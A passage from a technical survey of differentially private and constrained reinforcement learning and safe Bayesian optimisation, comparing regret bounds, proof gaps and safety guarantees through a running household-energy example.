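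The additional √S arises because the learner can't tell which context a report belongs to. Suppose there are 100 types of household, all equally common, and a million reports. If the type is public, each type's average uses 10,000 reports and includes only their noise. If the type is private, every household must send a noisy entry for all 100 types, or the pattern of entries would reveal its type. The sum for one type then contains a million noise terms but still only 10,000 real responses. That is 100 times as many noise terms as with public types, so the noise in the sum is √100 = 10 times as large.

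In Richard's algorithm, the household starts with a list of S zeros and changes the entry for its own type to a one if it received the reward. It then randomises the list, keeping a one with probability 1/2 and turning each zero into a one with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.38 for ε = 0.5. With 100 types, a typical report contains about 38 ones, of which at most one is real. The list needs no entries for actions, because the coordinator knows which action its policy prescribes for each type, and this saves a factor of √A.

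For longer episodes, Richard proved a lower bound of order HS√(AK)/ε and an upper bound of order H²S²√(AK)/ε for small ε. These improve on Garcelon and colleagues' bounds by factors of √S and H√A respectively. Part of the gain in the upper bound comes from having each household report only one randomly chosen step of its day, which needs less noise than reporting the whole day. The two bounds still differ by a factor of HS. The older algorithm is better when privacy is weak, and Richard recommends it once ε exceeds about H√A, which is 7 in the household example.

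The table uses S = 5, A = 3, H = 4, ε = 0.5 and a million episodes. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the numbers show only how the bounds compare. The largest possible regret is 4 million.

| Result | Whom users trust | Regret over K episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietri and colleagues | Learner | H²√(SAK) + S²AH³/ε | 72,000 |
| Qiao and Wang | Learner | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³/ε | 41,000 |
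| Lower bound of Vietri and colleagues | Learner | √(HSAK) + SAH/ε | 7,900 |
| Garcelon and colleagues, privacy term | Nobody | H³S²A√K/ε | 9.6 million |
| Richard | Nobody | H²S²√(AK)/ε | 1.4 million |
| Richard's lower bound | Nobody | HS√(AK)/ε | 69,000 |

Garcelon and colleagues and Richard assume that the transition probabilities are the same in every block, while the other rows allow them to differ.

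Even a regret of 41,000 allows about 10,000 days on which a household loses all its possible reward. Richard's lower bound for longer episodes relies on this kind of loss. In the problem he constructs, the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one, and the household stays there for the rest of the episode. If the bad state were a burnt-out cable, it would add at most four blocks of lost income to the regret.

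### Linear models and a disputed rate

Tables become useless when there are too many states to visit them all. Researchers then use one of two models with d known features. In a *linear mixture* model, the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known models, and the learner estimates the weights. In a *linear Markov decision process*, both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features of the state and action. The value of any policy is then also linear in these features, so the learner can estimate values directly without first learning the transition probabilities.

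In *Differentially Private Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, Luyo, Garcelon and colleagues (2021) studied the linear mixture model under both joint and local privacy. In this model each episode adds one fixed term to a running sum, so a trusted learner can use the binary tree mechanism. Over K episodes, their algorithm's regret is of order √(K/ε) under joint privacy and K^(3/4)/√ε under local privacy.

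The tree is not enough on its own in a linear Markov decision process, because the learner fits the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and this estimate changes whenever the policy does. Each update therefore recomputes the contribution of every past episode and must add fresh noise. Luyo and colleagues limit the number of updates by changing the policy only once per batch of episodes, which gives a regret of order K^(3/5)/ε^(2/5) under joint privacy. They found no locally private algorithm for this case.

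The exponent 3/5 comes from balancing two sources of regret. With batches of B episodes, the learner updates K/B times, and splitting the privacy budget among these updates gives noise proportional to √(K/B)/ε. This noise adds regret of order K^(3/4)/(B^(1/4)√ε), while acting on outdated information within a batch adds regret of order B. The two are equal when B is K^(3/5)/ε^(2/5), which means about 250 updates for a million episodes and ε = 1. Updating after every episode would give regret of order K^(3/4)/√ε.

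Ngo, Vietri and Wu (2022), in *Improved Regret for Differentially Private Exploration in Linear MDP*, claimed a rate of √K. Their algorithm updates the policy only when the data have changed enough, which they calculated would happen about log K times. With so few updates, each needs much less noise.

| Model | Whom users trust | Growth with K and ε | K = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | Learner | √(K/ε) | 1,400 |
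| Linear mixture | Nobody | K^(3/4)/√ε | 45,000 |
| Linear Markov decision process | Learner | K^(3/5)/ε^(2/5) | 5,300 |
| The same, as claimed by Ngo and colleagues | Learner | √K + √(K/ε) | 2,400 |

Four years later, He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, reported a gap in the proof of the √K rate. They name both the paper by Ngo and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Sahu that builds on the same argument.

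The gap is that two steps of the proof require a matrix never to shrink. This matrix records which features the learner has seen, and its determinant triggers the updates. Without privacy, each episode can only add to the matrix, but the tree's noise differs between episodes, so the noisy matrix can shrink in some directions.

The first problem is the count of updates. The algorithm keeps one matrix for each step of the episode and updates when any of their determinants has doubled. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the product of all the determinants must also have doubled, which can happen only about log K times. But with two matrices, one determinant could grow from 100 to 210 while noise reduces the other from 100 to 80. The product would rise from 10,000 to 16,800, which is less than double, so the argument no longer limits the number of updates. The privacy accounting relies on the same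 limit, because Ngo and colleagues use it to set the noise.

The second step compares the learner's uncertainty at the last update with its uncertainty now. If the matrix only grows, the two differ by at most a constant factor between updates. He and Zhou point out that if the matrix is noisy, the ratio can grow exponentially with d, which invalidates the regret bound.

He and Zhou conclude that K^(3/5) is currently the best established rate for linear Markov decision processes under joint privacy. A proof that closes the gap might still reach √K. The gap does not affect the √K rate for linear mixtures.

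*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026), a later paper by one of the two critics, shows how to avoid the problem, though for a slower algorithm. The learner acts on the noisy matrix, but the proof compares that matrix with a hypothetical noise-free one that, unlike the noisy one, only grows. This comparison adds a regret term proportional to the batch size. The algorithm updates on a fixed schedule, so its privacy doesn't depend on counting data-driven updates.

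### Noise in the policy itself

The algorithms described so far add noise to statistics and then choose the action that looks best. A second group randomises the policy or the steps that improve it.

He and Zhou also give an algorithm for value functions that need not be linear. It scores each candidate function on how well it fits the data and how high a reward it predicts, then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(c · score). Stronger privacy requires a smaller c. If the best candidate leads a rival by 100 points, the rival is about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn at c = 0.1, but only 2.7 times less likely at c = 0.01. The regret is again of order K^(3/5) under joint privacy.

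The idea was tested in a small simulation with four-step episodes and 243 candidate functions. The result recorded was the number of episodes the learner took to incur 95 per cent of its final regret.

| Problem | No privacy | No privacy, in batches | ε = 8 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 24 | 37 | 127 |
| Hard | 31 | 34 | 87 | 218 |

Both privacy levels are weak, so the simulation gives little idea of the delay at ε = 0.5.

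Policy optimisation, which is used in much of the training of large language models, directly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the reward. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) treats the dataset as a list of users, such as patients or prompts, and requires that replacing one user hardly changes the final policy. It defines privacy by user because changing one early response changes the policy and therefore every later response, so two datasets that differ in a single response don't arise naturally. The paper studies single-step problems.

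Their private version of policy gradient takes a fresh batch of m users for each update, averages their estimated gradients and adds Gaussian noise. Each user affects only one update, so the method need not divide the privacy budget across updates. Without privacy, it needs about 1/α⁴ users to find a policy whose gradient has length at most α. Privacy adds about √d/(α³ε) users, where d is now the number of parameters. They describe this addition as lower-order because it grows more slowly than 1/α⁴ as α shrinks.

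This is true for fixed d and ε, but the number of parameters, d, matters a great deal. Privacy accounts for the smaller share of the users needed only when the target α is below ε/√d. With ε = 0.5, that threshold is 0.05 for 100 parameters and 0.0005 for a million.

He extends private policy optimisation to longer episodes and to rewards that an adversary may change between episodes. Over K episodes, the regret is of order K^(3/4), with privacy terms of order K^(5/8) and K^(1/2). For a million episodes these are about 32,000, 5,600 and 1,000, before constants and other factors. The privacy terms look small partly because the underlying method learns slowly. Other researchers have reached regret of order √K without privacy when rewards are linear in the transition features. The method also requires the learner to see the reward of every possible action after each episode, and the household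 coordinator does not see all of these rewards.

Noise in the policy can affect the load on the cable directly, unlike noise in a meter reading. The next household receives prices from the altered policy, so an unlucky draw of the noise can raise the load before anyone has seen a response. None of these algorithms checks the new policy before using it. A coordinator could add a check after the noise, and this would use no more of the privacy budget if it relied only on statistics already released privately. The check would still need confidence bounds on the policy's costs, which the regret analysis does not provide.

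## 2021 to 2026: constrained reinforcement learning with noisy or private costs

To check a policy before using it, a learner needs an upper bound on its cost. Algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes compute such bounds. Since 2021, several of them have stayed within a budget in every episode while learning, but none of these algorithms protects privacy.

Suppose the coordinator now has to limit wear on a transformer, which ages faster when it runs hot. Each six-hour block adds wear between 0 and 1, depending on the household battery's charge and the price. The expected wear over a day must not exceed 2. The coordinator does not know how prices affect the battery or how much wear each combination of charge and price causes, and its wear readings are noisy. Because the limit covers a whole day, a policy may cause heavy wear in one block and offset it with less wear in the others.

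Papers differ in how they count violations. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, describe an older line of work that adds up expected cost minus budget over all episodes, so a day with a wear of 3 and a day with a wear of 1 cancel out. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues counted only the overshoots. The total overshoot of their algorithms grows like √K over K episodes, so overshoots become rarer or smaller but still happen. Yu and colleagues require every episode's policy to stay within the budget, with high probability over the whole run. In 2021, Liu and colleagues published the first algorithm with both this guarantee and a regret bound that grows more slowly than K.

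Such a learner needs a safe starting point, so it is given a baseline policy, such as the old tariff, and that policy's expected cost, which must be strictly below the budget. The slack is the budget minus this cost. If the budget for wear is 2 per day and the old tariff causes an expected wear of 1 per day, the slack is 1.

### Overestimating the cost

In a bandit, the learner can add the half-width of the confidence interval to an action's estimated cost. This is not enough in a problem with states, because the learner may also misjudge the transition probabilities. The coordinator may know exactly that a full battery adds a wear of 0.9 in the evening, but believe that a low noon price leads to a full battery 10 per cent of the time when the true figure is 30 per cent. It then expects a wear of 0.09 from this cause instead of 0.27.

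The pessimistic cost of an action in a given state and block is therefore

average observed cost + R + U.

R = √(L/n) accounts for noise in the cost readings, and U accounts for errors in the transition probabilities. Here n is the number of visits and L = log(HSAK/δ′). As before, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps per episode and δ′ is a small failure probability.

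The proofs find a large enough U by comparing a policy's expected cost under the true model with its expected cost under another plausible model. The difference is the expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of the errors in the transition probabilities multiplied by the cost still to come. Because the cost still to come is at most H, Bura and colleagues set U in their 2022 algorithm, DOPE, to 2H times the total uncertainty in the next-state probabilities.

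Yu and colleagues noticed that this is too cautious. If the learner overestimates the chance of some next states, it must underestimate the chance of others by the same total, so the errors matter only if different next states lead to different future costs. Yu and colleagues therefore use the variance of the future cost, much as Qiao and Wang do for future rewards. This reduces the main factor in U from 2H to 8√H.

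The new factor is smaller than DOPE's only for episodes of more than 16 steps. For the household's four blocks, it is 16, compared with 8 for DOPE. Yu and colleagues also found a small flaw in DOPE. Its proof requires that the bonus never increase, but the bonus can increase as data come in. A slightly larger bonus that depends only on the number of visits fixes this.

### Overestimating the reward

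The algorithm of Yu and colleagues, DOPE+, works as follows.

1. *Play the baseline.* For the first K₀ episodes, the learner uses only the baseline policy and records what happens.
2. *Estimate the model.* It computes average rewards, average costs and a confidence set for the transition probabilities.
3. *Adjust both estimates.* It raises each cost by R + U and each reward by (H/slack) × (3R + U), up to a cap.
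4. *Plan.* It looks for the policy and the plausible transition model that together give the highest adjusted reward, subject to an adjusted cost within the budget.
5. *Act.* It follows this policy for one episode and updates its counts.

The planning problem in step 4 is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Each variable is the probability of being in a particular state, taking a particular action and moving to a particular next state.

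The adjusted cost keeps the policy safe because U is large enough to cover the difference between the true model and the one the learner picks in step 4, even if that is the most favourable plausible model. The higher reward offsets this caution by leading the learner to try mixtures of the baseline and policies it cannot yet certify as safe, much like the bonus in Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit algorithm. With four blocks, the bonus multiplies U by 4 when the slack is 1 and by 40 when the slack is 0.1.

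### How the slack affects regret

DOPE+ can leave the baseline once the baseline itself passes the pessimistic test. Its expected cost plus the bonuses along its path must fit within the budget, so the bonuses must fit within the slack. Yu and colleagues show that this takes at most

K₀ = H³S²A/slack²

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The full regret bound, again without constants and logarithms, is

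(H/slack) × (H^1.5 · S√(AK) + H⁴S³A/slack).

The table gives the main terms for the household example with S = 5, A = 3, H = 4 and a million episodes. The largest possible regret is 4 million.

| Algorithm | Published by | Main term of the regret | Slack 1 | Slack 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | H³√(S³AK)/slack | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| DOPE | Bura and colleagues, 2022 | H³√(S²AK)/slack | 550,000 | 5.5 million |
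| DOPE+ | Yu and colleagues | H^2.5 · √(S²AK)/slack | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| Lower bound without a budget | | H^1.5 · √(SAK) | 31,000 | 31,000 |

When the slack is a fixed fraction of H, the regret bound of DOPE+ grows with H at the same rate as the lower bound but is larger by a factor of √S. As with bandits, it is unclear how much of the 1/slack factor any algorithm could avoid.

The second term of the bound does not grow with K, but it can still be larger than the main term. In the example, it is 384,000 for a slack of 1 and 38 million for a slack of 0.1. With a slack of 1, the main term becomes larger only after about 1.9 million days.

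The constants matter even more. One example is a run of a billion days that uses DOPE's corrected bonus with δ′ = 0.0035, which gives a total failure probability of about 5 per cent. If the old tariff always sets the same price and the battery is equally often at each of its five levels, the bonuses fit within a slack of 1 after about 740,000 visits to each level in each block, or 3.7 million days. The bonus in the DOPE+ theorem has an extra term of 10⁴H²S²L²/n, which would keep the coordinator on the old tariff for the whole billion days.

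Yu and colleagues compared DOPE and DOPE+ in a simulation with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs. Neither algorithm exceeded the budget, and DOPE+ had lower regret. But with the constants in the theorems, neither could have stopped using its baseline policy within 200,000 episodes, because the bonuses alone would have exceeded any possible budget. The simulation must therefore have used smaller bonuses. It shows that the method can work when tuned, but it does not test the proven guarantee.

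### Testing a policy on many plausible models

Counting visits doesn't work when the state is something like a car's position and speed, because the car rarely returns to exactly the same state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models such a system with Gaussian processes. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The learner treats the cost function as known, so all its uncertainty about a policy's cost comes from how the system moves.

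Ideally the learner would check each policy against the worst plausible model, but finding that model is usually intractable. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead draws M random models before learning starts. As data arrive, it clips every model to the current confidence intervals, so the models come closer together. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward under the average model that satisfies

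expected cost under model i ≤ budget − margin, for every i from 1 to M.

If M is large enough, at least one of the models is very likely to be within ζ of the truth. The learner cannot identify which one, so it requires the policy to be safe under all of them. The margin, ζ√d_x · T²C_max/σ_w, covers the remaining distance. Here d_x is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise in the system's movement.

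More noise reduces this margin because it makes the distributions predicted by two slightly different models overlap more. With little noise, the models soon predict clearly different paths. For four state variables, 100 steps, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ = 0.000005.

Guaranteeing such a close model takes an enormous number of samples. For a failure probability of δ′, the theorem requires

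M ≥ log δ′ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

B is the bound on the RKHS norm, and φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function stays within ζ of zero. With B = 1, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ′ = 0.05, the bound requires about 3,300 models for two state variables and about 3.6 million for four. φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

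SBSRL also differs from DOPE+ in requiring each policy to visit states about which the model is sufficiently uncertain, instead of adding an exploration bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet it, the learner stops exploring and plays the best policy it can certify as safe. With high probability, every policy up to then has been safe. The final policy is also, with high probability, nearly as good as any that the learner could have reached from its starting policies through a continuous series of policies, each safe by some margin.

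Vignola and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulations: swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. In five runs of each, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks.

They also ran it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. They first trained the models on recorded drives, then let the car continue learning on the track. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. The car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so the theorem does not apply to this experiment.

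### Costs that change or that someone corrupts

All these guarantees assume the system stays the same, so that averaging brings the estimates closer to the truth. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary change the distributions of rewards and costs from one episode to the next. It adds up the differences between each episode's expected costs and the fixed list of costs that best fits all episodes, then does the same for rewards. The total corruption C is the larger of the two sums.

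For example, suppose a price normally causes a wear of 0.4, but causes 0.9 on 5 per cent of days. Over 10,000 days, C is 500 × 0.5 = 250. The average wear is 0.425, and more data does not bring it back to 0.4. If the disturbances of 0.5 went up and down equally often, they would shift the average by only about 0.001.

When C is known, their algorithm widens each confidence interval by C/n + C/K, where n is the number of visits and K the number of episodes. The first term covers the case where all the corruption fell on those n visits. In the example, it is still 0.25 after 1,000 visits. The regret and the sum of all overshoots are both at most of order √K + C. For K = 10,000, √K is 100 and C is 250. If the bad days continue at the same rate for a million days, √K is 1,000 and C is 25,000, so corruption accounts for nearly all of the bound.

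The algorithm uses the wider intervals to estimate both costs and rewards optimistically, so it may try a policy that could exceed the budget, which DOPE+ would not try. When C is unknown, a second algorithm runs several copies with different guesses for C and learns which one to follow. Its regret and violations are of the same order.

The linear growth with C is consistent with a 2009 impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues. When an adversary chooses the constraints, no learner can keep both regret and violations below order K if its regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the constraints on average. A learner that knows C can still violate the constraints on some days, because even exact knowledge of yesterday's costs does not reveal whether a price will cause a wear of 0.4 or 0.9 tomorrow. It could rule out violations only by always planning for 0.9.

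Here the adversary changes the actual wear, and the readings reflect the change. If the wear were 0.9 every day, C would be zero, because the learner could learn the new value. Stradi and colleagues' bound doesn't cover tampered meters, whose readings no longer match the actual wear.

### Private constraints in a known model

Sometimes the costs are known but confidential. If the coordinator plans around one neighbourhood's limits, the prices it publishes may reveal information about the people there. *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations* (Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that orders drugs for its branches from several pharmacies. The amount each branch needs reveals how many patients there have a certain disease, but the published delivery plan must still meet every branch's needs.

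Ordinary Gaussian noise is unsuitable here because it can loosen a limit by any amount. Muñoz Medina and colleagues draw noise η from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, and cut it off at −s and s. They then subtract the largest possible noise:

released limit = true limit − s + η, with s = (Δ/ε) · log(m(e^ε − 1)/δ + 1).

Δ is the sensitivity, m is the number of limits, and the noise has scale Δ/ε before the cut-off. Since η never exceeds s, the released limit never exceeds the true one. If the result falls below the lowest limit any dataset could produce, the method releases that lowest limit instead.

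If one person's data can change the wear budget of 2 by at most 0.02, then s is 0.44 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The released budget lies between 1.11 and 2 and averages 1.56. The coordinator can publish any policy it computes from this budget if the rest of the problem is public.

The δ must be positive because some outputs that are safe for one dataset are unsafe for another. For example, one person's data might lower the true budget from 2 to 1.98. With δ = 0, any output that is possible for one dataset must also be possible for the other. The coordinator could then never release 1.99, because it would also have to risk releasing 1.99 when the true budget is only 1.98. Changing one person's data after another extends the argument to all datasets. Only policies that are safe for every possible dataset remain, so the best private method ignores the data. A positive δ allows a few outputs to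 be possible for only one of the two datasets. In the example, the released budget lies between 1.98 and 2 with a probability of 5 in a million, half of δ.

Muñoz Medina and colleagues proved that the lost value is nearly unavoidable. For a single limit of this kind, where reducing the budget by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.1, their method loses at most 0.89. Any private method that never breaks the limit must lose at least 0.10 on average in some problems.

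Earlier work left open how to protect the constraint coefficients, such as the wear each action causes. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2024) solved this by moving the coefficients in the opposite direction.

1. They choose a public maximum for each coefficient.
2. They add s plus bounded noise to every non-zero coefficient. The noise is at least −s, so no coefficient becomes smaller.
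3. They reduce any result above the public maximum to that maximum.
4. They solve the optimisation problem with the new coefficients.

In a Markov decision process, the coefficients multiply the expected numbers of visits to states, which cannot be negative. Raising the coefficients therefore never lowers a policy's computed cost, so any policy that satisfies the private constraint also satisfies the true one. A solution always exists if some policy is safe even when every coefficient is at its maximum. That policy serves a similar purpose to the safe baseline in DOPE, but here the guarantee holds with certainty because the coordinator knows the true coefficients.

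In the simulation, an agent crossed a grid with hazardous squares to reach a goal. Each hazard had a true coefficient of 1 and a public maximum of 3. Averaged over 100 noise draws, privacy reduced the value of the policy by 18.35 per cent at ε = 2 and by 9.45 per cent at ε = 3. Both settings give much weaker privacy than the ε = 0.5 used for the households. At ε = 3, the probability of an output may differ by a factor of 20.

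Stronger privacy raises the average coefficient. In an illustrative case with ten coefficients of 1, each changing by at most 0.1 between neighbouring datasets, and δ = 10⁻⁵, the average rises to 1.56 at ε = 3. At ε = 0.5 it would rise to 3.68 without the maximum, so the planner would treat most hazards as if they were the worst possible.

*Differentially Private Linear Programming* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2025) protects the coefficients, the limits and the objective together, dividing ε among them. It raises the coefficients and lowers the limits as before, but adds ordinary, unbounded Laplace noise to the objective, because a wrong objective can lead to a poor policy but not to an unsafe one. This version also protects the underlying records, so it covers a person whose data affect several coefficients.

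The new method was tested on an advertising problem with five advertisers, ten groups of web pages and a very lenient δ of 0.1. At ε = 0.25, an older method by Hsu and colleagues violated up to 51 per cent of the constraints, while the new one violated none. At ε = 2, protecting everything reduced revenue by about 20 per cent. The method of Muñoz Medina and colleagues reduced it by only about 0.5 per cent, but left the constraint coefficients unprotected.

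Most of the loss came from the noisy objective. At ε = 1, the loss was 28.25 per cent when ε was split equally, and 16.88 per cent when 99 per cent of ε went to the objective. The method guaranteed safety in both cases. It can also hide which states of a Markov decision process are hazardous, but it must then also raise the coefficients of harmless states that could have been hazardous.

### What a private learner with a budget would need

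No published algorithm seems to learn an unknown constrained Markov decision process privately while keeping within its cost budget in every episode. He and Zhou's 2026 paper, among the newest on private reinforcement learning, covers only reward. The following calculation combines the existing methods to illustrate what such an algorithm would involve, but it is not a published theorem.

In the simplest case, the coordinator is allowed to see the battery's state but not its wear. Suppose the household's device adds Gaussian noise to its four wear readings each day. One day's list can change by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, so σ = 19.4 protects the whole list at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. As in the bandit case, the coordinator only has to increase the noise scale in R. U stays the same because the transition data are exact.

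If the state needs protection too, a trusted coordinator can keep private counts. Assume that every noisy count is within E of the true one, and that each wear reading lies between 0 and 1. For a given state, price and block, let n be the true number of visits, ñ the noisy number, c the true total wear and c̃ the noisy total. The error that privacy adds to the average wear is

|c̃/ñ − c/n| ≤ |c̃ − c|/ñ + (c/n) · |n − ñ|/ñ ≤ 2E/ñ.

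The same steps apply to the probabilities of the S possible next states. Together, their errors are at most (S + 1)E/ñ. Since the wear still to come is at most H, the two parts of the cost bonus become

R = √(L/(ñ − E)) + 2E/ñ,

U = old U + 2H(S + 1)E/ñ,

where the old U also uses ñ − E, the smallest possible number of real visits. The learner must stay on the baseline until these larger bonuses fit within the slack. R counts twice, because the estimated wear may already be too high by R before the learner adds the bonus. Over a day, privacy therefore adds H(4 + 2H(S + 1))E/ñ, which is 208E/ñ in the household example.

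The learner now counts wear as well as visits, rewards and transitions, so in Vietri and colleagues' formula for E, each kind of count gets a quarter of the privacy budget instead of a third. For ε = 0.5 and a billion days, E is about 574,000. The next table uses this value, DOPE's corrected bonus and a slack of 1.

| What privacy protects | Where the noise enters | Days on the old tariff |
|---|---|---|
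| Nothing | | 3.7 million |
| The day's wear readings | At the household | 20 million |
| The household's whole day | In the trusted coordinator's counts | 640 million |

These numbers come from worst-case bounds, and even the smallest is about 10,000 years, so only the comparison is informative. Noise added at the household delays the coordinator less than noise added by a trusted coordinator. This is because the method in the middle row hides much less, since the coordinator sees every battery state, and uses a simpler mechanism with smaller constants. The last row may be too low. With the larger E that follows from Vietri and colleagues' guarantee for a single counter, the coordinator would never leave the old tariff during the billion days.

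Halving the slack quadruples the visits needed to control sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, but only doubles the visits needed to control the error from private counts, which shrinks like 1/n. Up to constants and logarithms, private counts require about H³S²A/(ε · slack) baseline episodes, which is the K₀ of DOPE+ with one factor of slack replaced by ε. Privacy would therefore matter less, relative to sampling, for a learner that starts close to its limit.

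After the baseline phase, the extra bonuses would add regret that grows only with powers of log K. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) similarly shows that joint privacy adds only a lower-order term to the regret of learners without a budget. With local noise on every count, E grows like √K/ε. The privacy error would then shrink at the same slow rate as the sampling error, and the baseline phase would grow like 1/(ε · slack)².

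A full proof would also need valid transition probabilities for the planning step. Noisy counts do not always give these, though Qiao and Wang's adjusted counts could. The proof of DOPE+ further requires that the bonus never increase, but noisy visit counts, unlike true ones, can fall and so raise it. The baseline might then pass the safety test one day and fail it the next. The learner could keep its tightest earlier bounds, as SafeOpt does, or return to the baseline whenever no policy passes. Either rule would use only counts that are already private, so it would not weaken the household's privacy protection.

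## 2024 to 2026: safety guarantees when assumptions about the noise fail

All the guarantees so far depend on constants that must be set before the first round, such as the noise scale R, the bound B on the RKHS norm and the Lipschitz constant L. Privacy changes only R, and in a known way. Since 2024, several papers have examined cases where these constants are wrong or the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Some of the remedies guard against the largest single error, an approach that works poorly for privacy noise.

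### A constant in place of the proved radius

SafeOpt is a method for safe Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune robots and other machines with few trials. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt had dropped the proved confidence radius. The proved multipliers for the posterior standard deviation are often so large that SafeOpt never tries anything new, so programmers use a constant instead, often 2, 3 or 4, which the safety theorem does not cover.

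To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 noisy datasets for each. With a multiplier of 2, the function left the interval somewhere in 27 per cent of cases on average. This is partly unsurprising, because the data covered inputs from 0 to 1 but the check ran from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the interval is only ±2, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

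The runs of SafeOpt itself are better evidence. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with a multiplier of 2 tried at least one unsafe action. With a proved multiplier and the true norm of 10, no run did. With the same formula and an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, where the theorem would have allowed about 100. These counts match the worst function in a larger comparison, and the averages over all 100 functions are much lower:

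| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Final performance is how far the learner got from the safety threshold towards the best value. Doubling the assumed norm as a precaution leaves more than two thirds of the runs stuck at the start.

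The proved multiplier in these runs is

B + (R/√λ) · √(log det(I + G/λ) + 2 log(1/δ′)),

with G and λ as in the Gaussian process formulas. The learner can compute it from the actions it has tried, without the maximum information gain. It still needs B.

A wrong kernel can also break the guarantee. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel's length scale four times too long, they counted safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs. For the worst function, they report violations in 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

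### Why users cannot supply the norm

Mathematicians have several formulas for the RKHS norm. Some approximate it from below using exact function values, which a learner with noisy readings does not have. Others express it through the function's frequencies. Fiedler and colleagues found none that gives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

For the squared exponential kernel with length scale l, a wave of frequency ω contributes about exp(l²ω²/4) times as much to the norm as a very slow wave of the same height. At one full cycle per length l, this factor is about 19,000, so a ripple a thousandth as high as the main curve can contribute about 19 times as much to the norm. An engineer with noisy measurements would not see such a ripple.

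A user can't find the bound B by trial and error, because the safety limit applies from the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of an algorithm that relies on such a bound. Vignola and colleagues still assume a known B in their 2026 method for reinforcement learning. They argue correctly that no learner could certify anything without some prior knowledge, but this doesn't help a user find B.

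### LoSBO: a bound on the slope and a bound on the noise

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, needs a known Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds in either direction. After trying x and reading y, the learner certifies every action x′ with

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With h = 0.5, L = 2, E = 0.1 and a reading of y = 1.0, the learner certifies every point within 0.2 of x as safe.

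The Gaussian process now only decides which certified action to try next. A wrong kernel or multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and the safety guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The guarantee does not require the noise to average to zero, so LoSBO remains safe with a tampered meter that always reads 0.2 too low, as long as E allows for that additional error.

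The comparison in the table favours LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which no real user can do. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that an upper bound on L is not trivial to determine in practice. Physical knowledge or a detailed simulation may provide one. Estimating L from trials on the machine would not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it does not in some unusual cases.

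### Estimating the norm from data

Another group kept the norm and tried to estimate it, first in *PACSBO* (2024) and then in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the later algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the data so far, up to noise, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as B.

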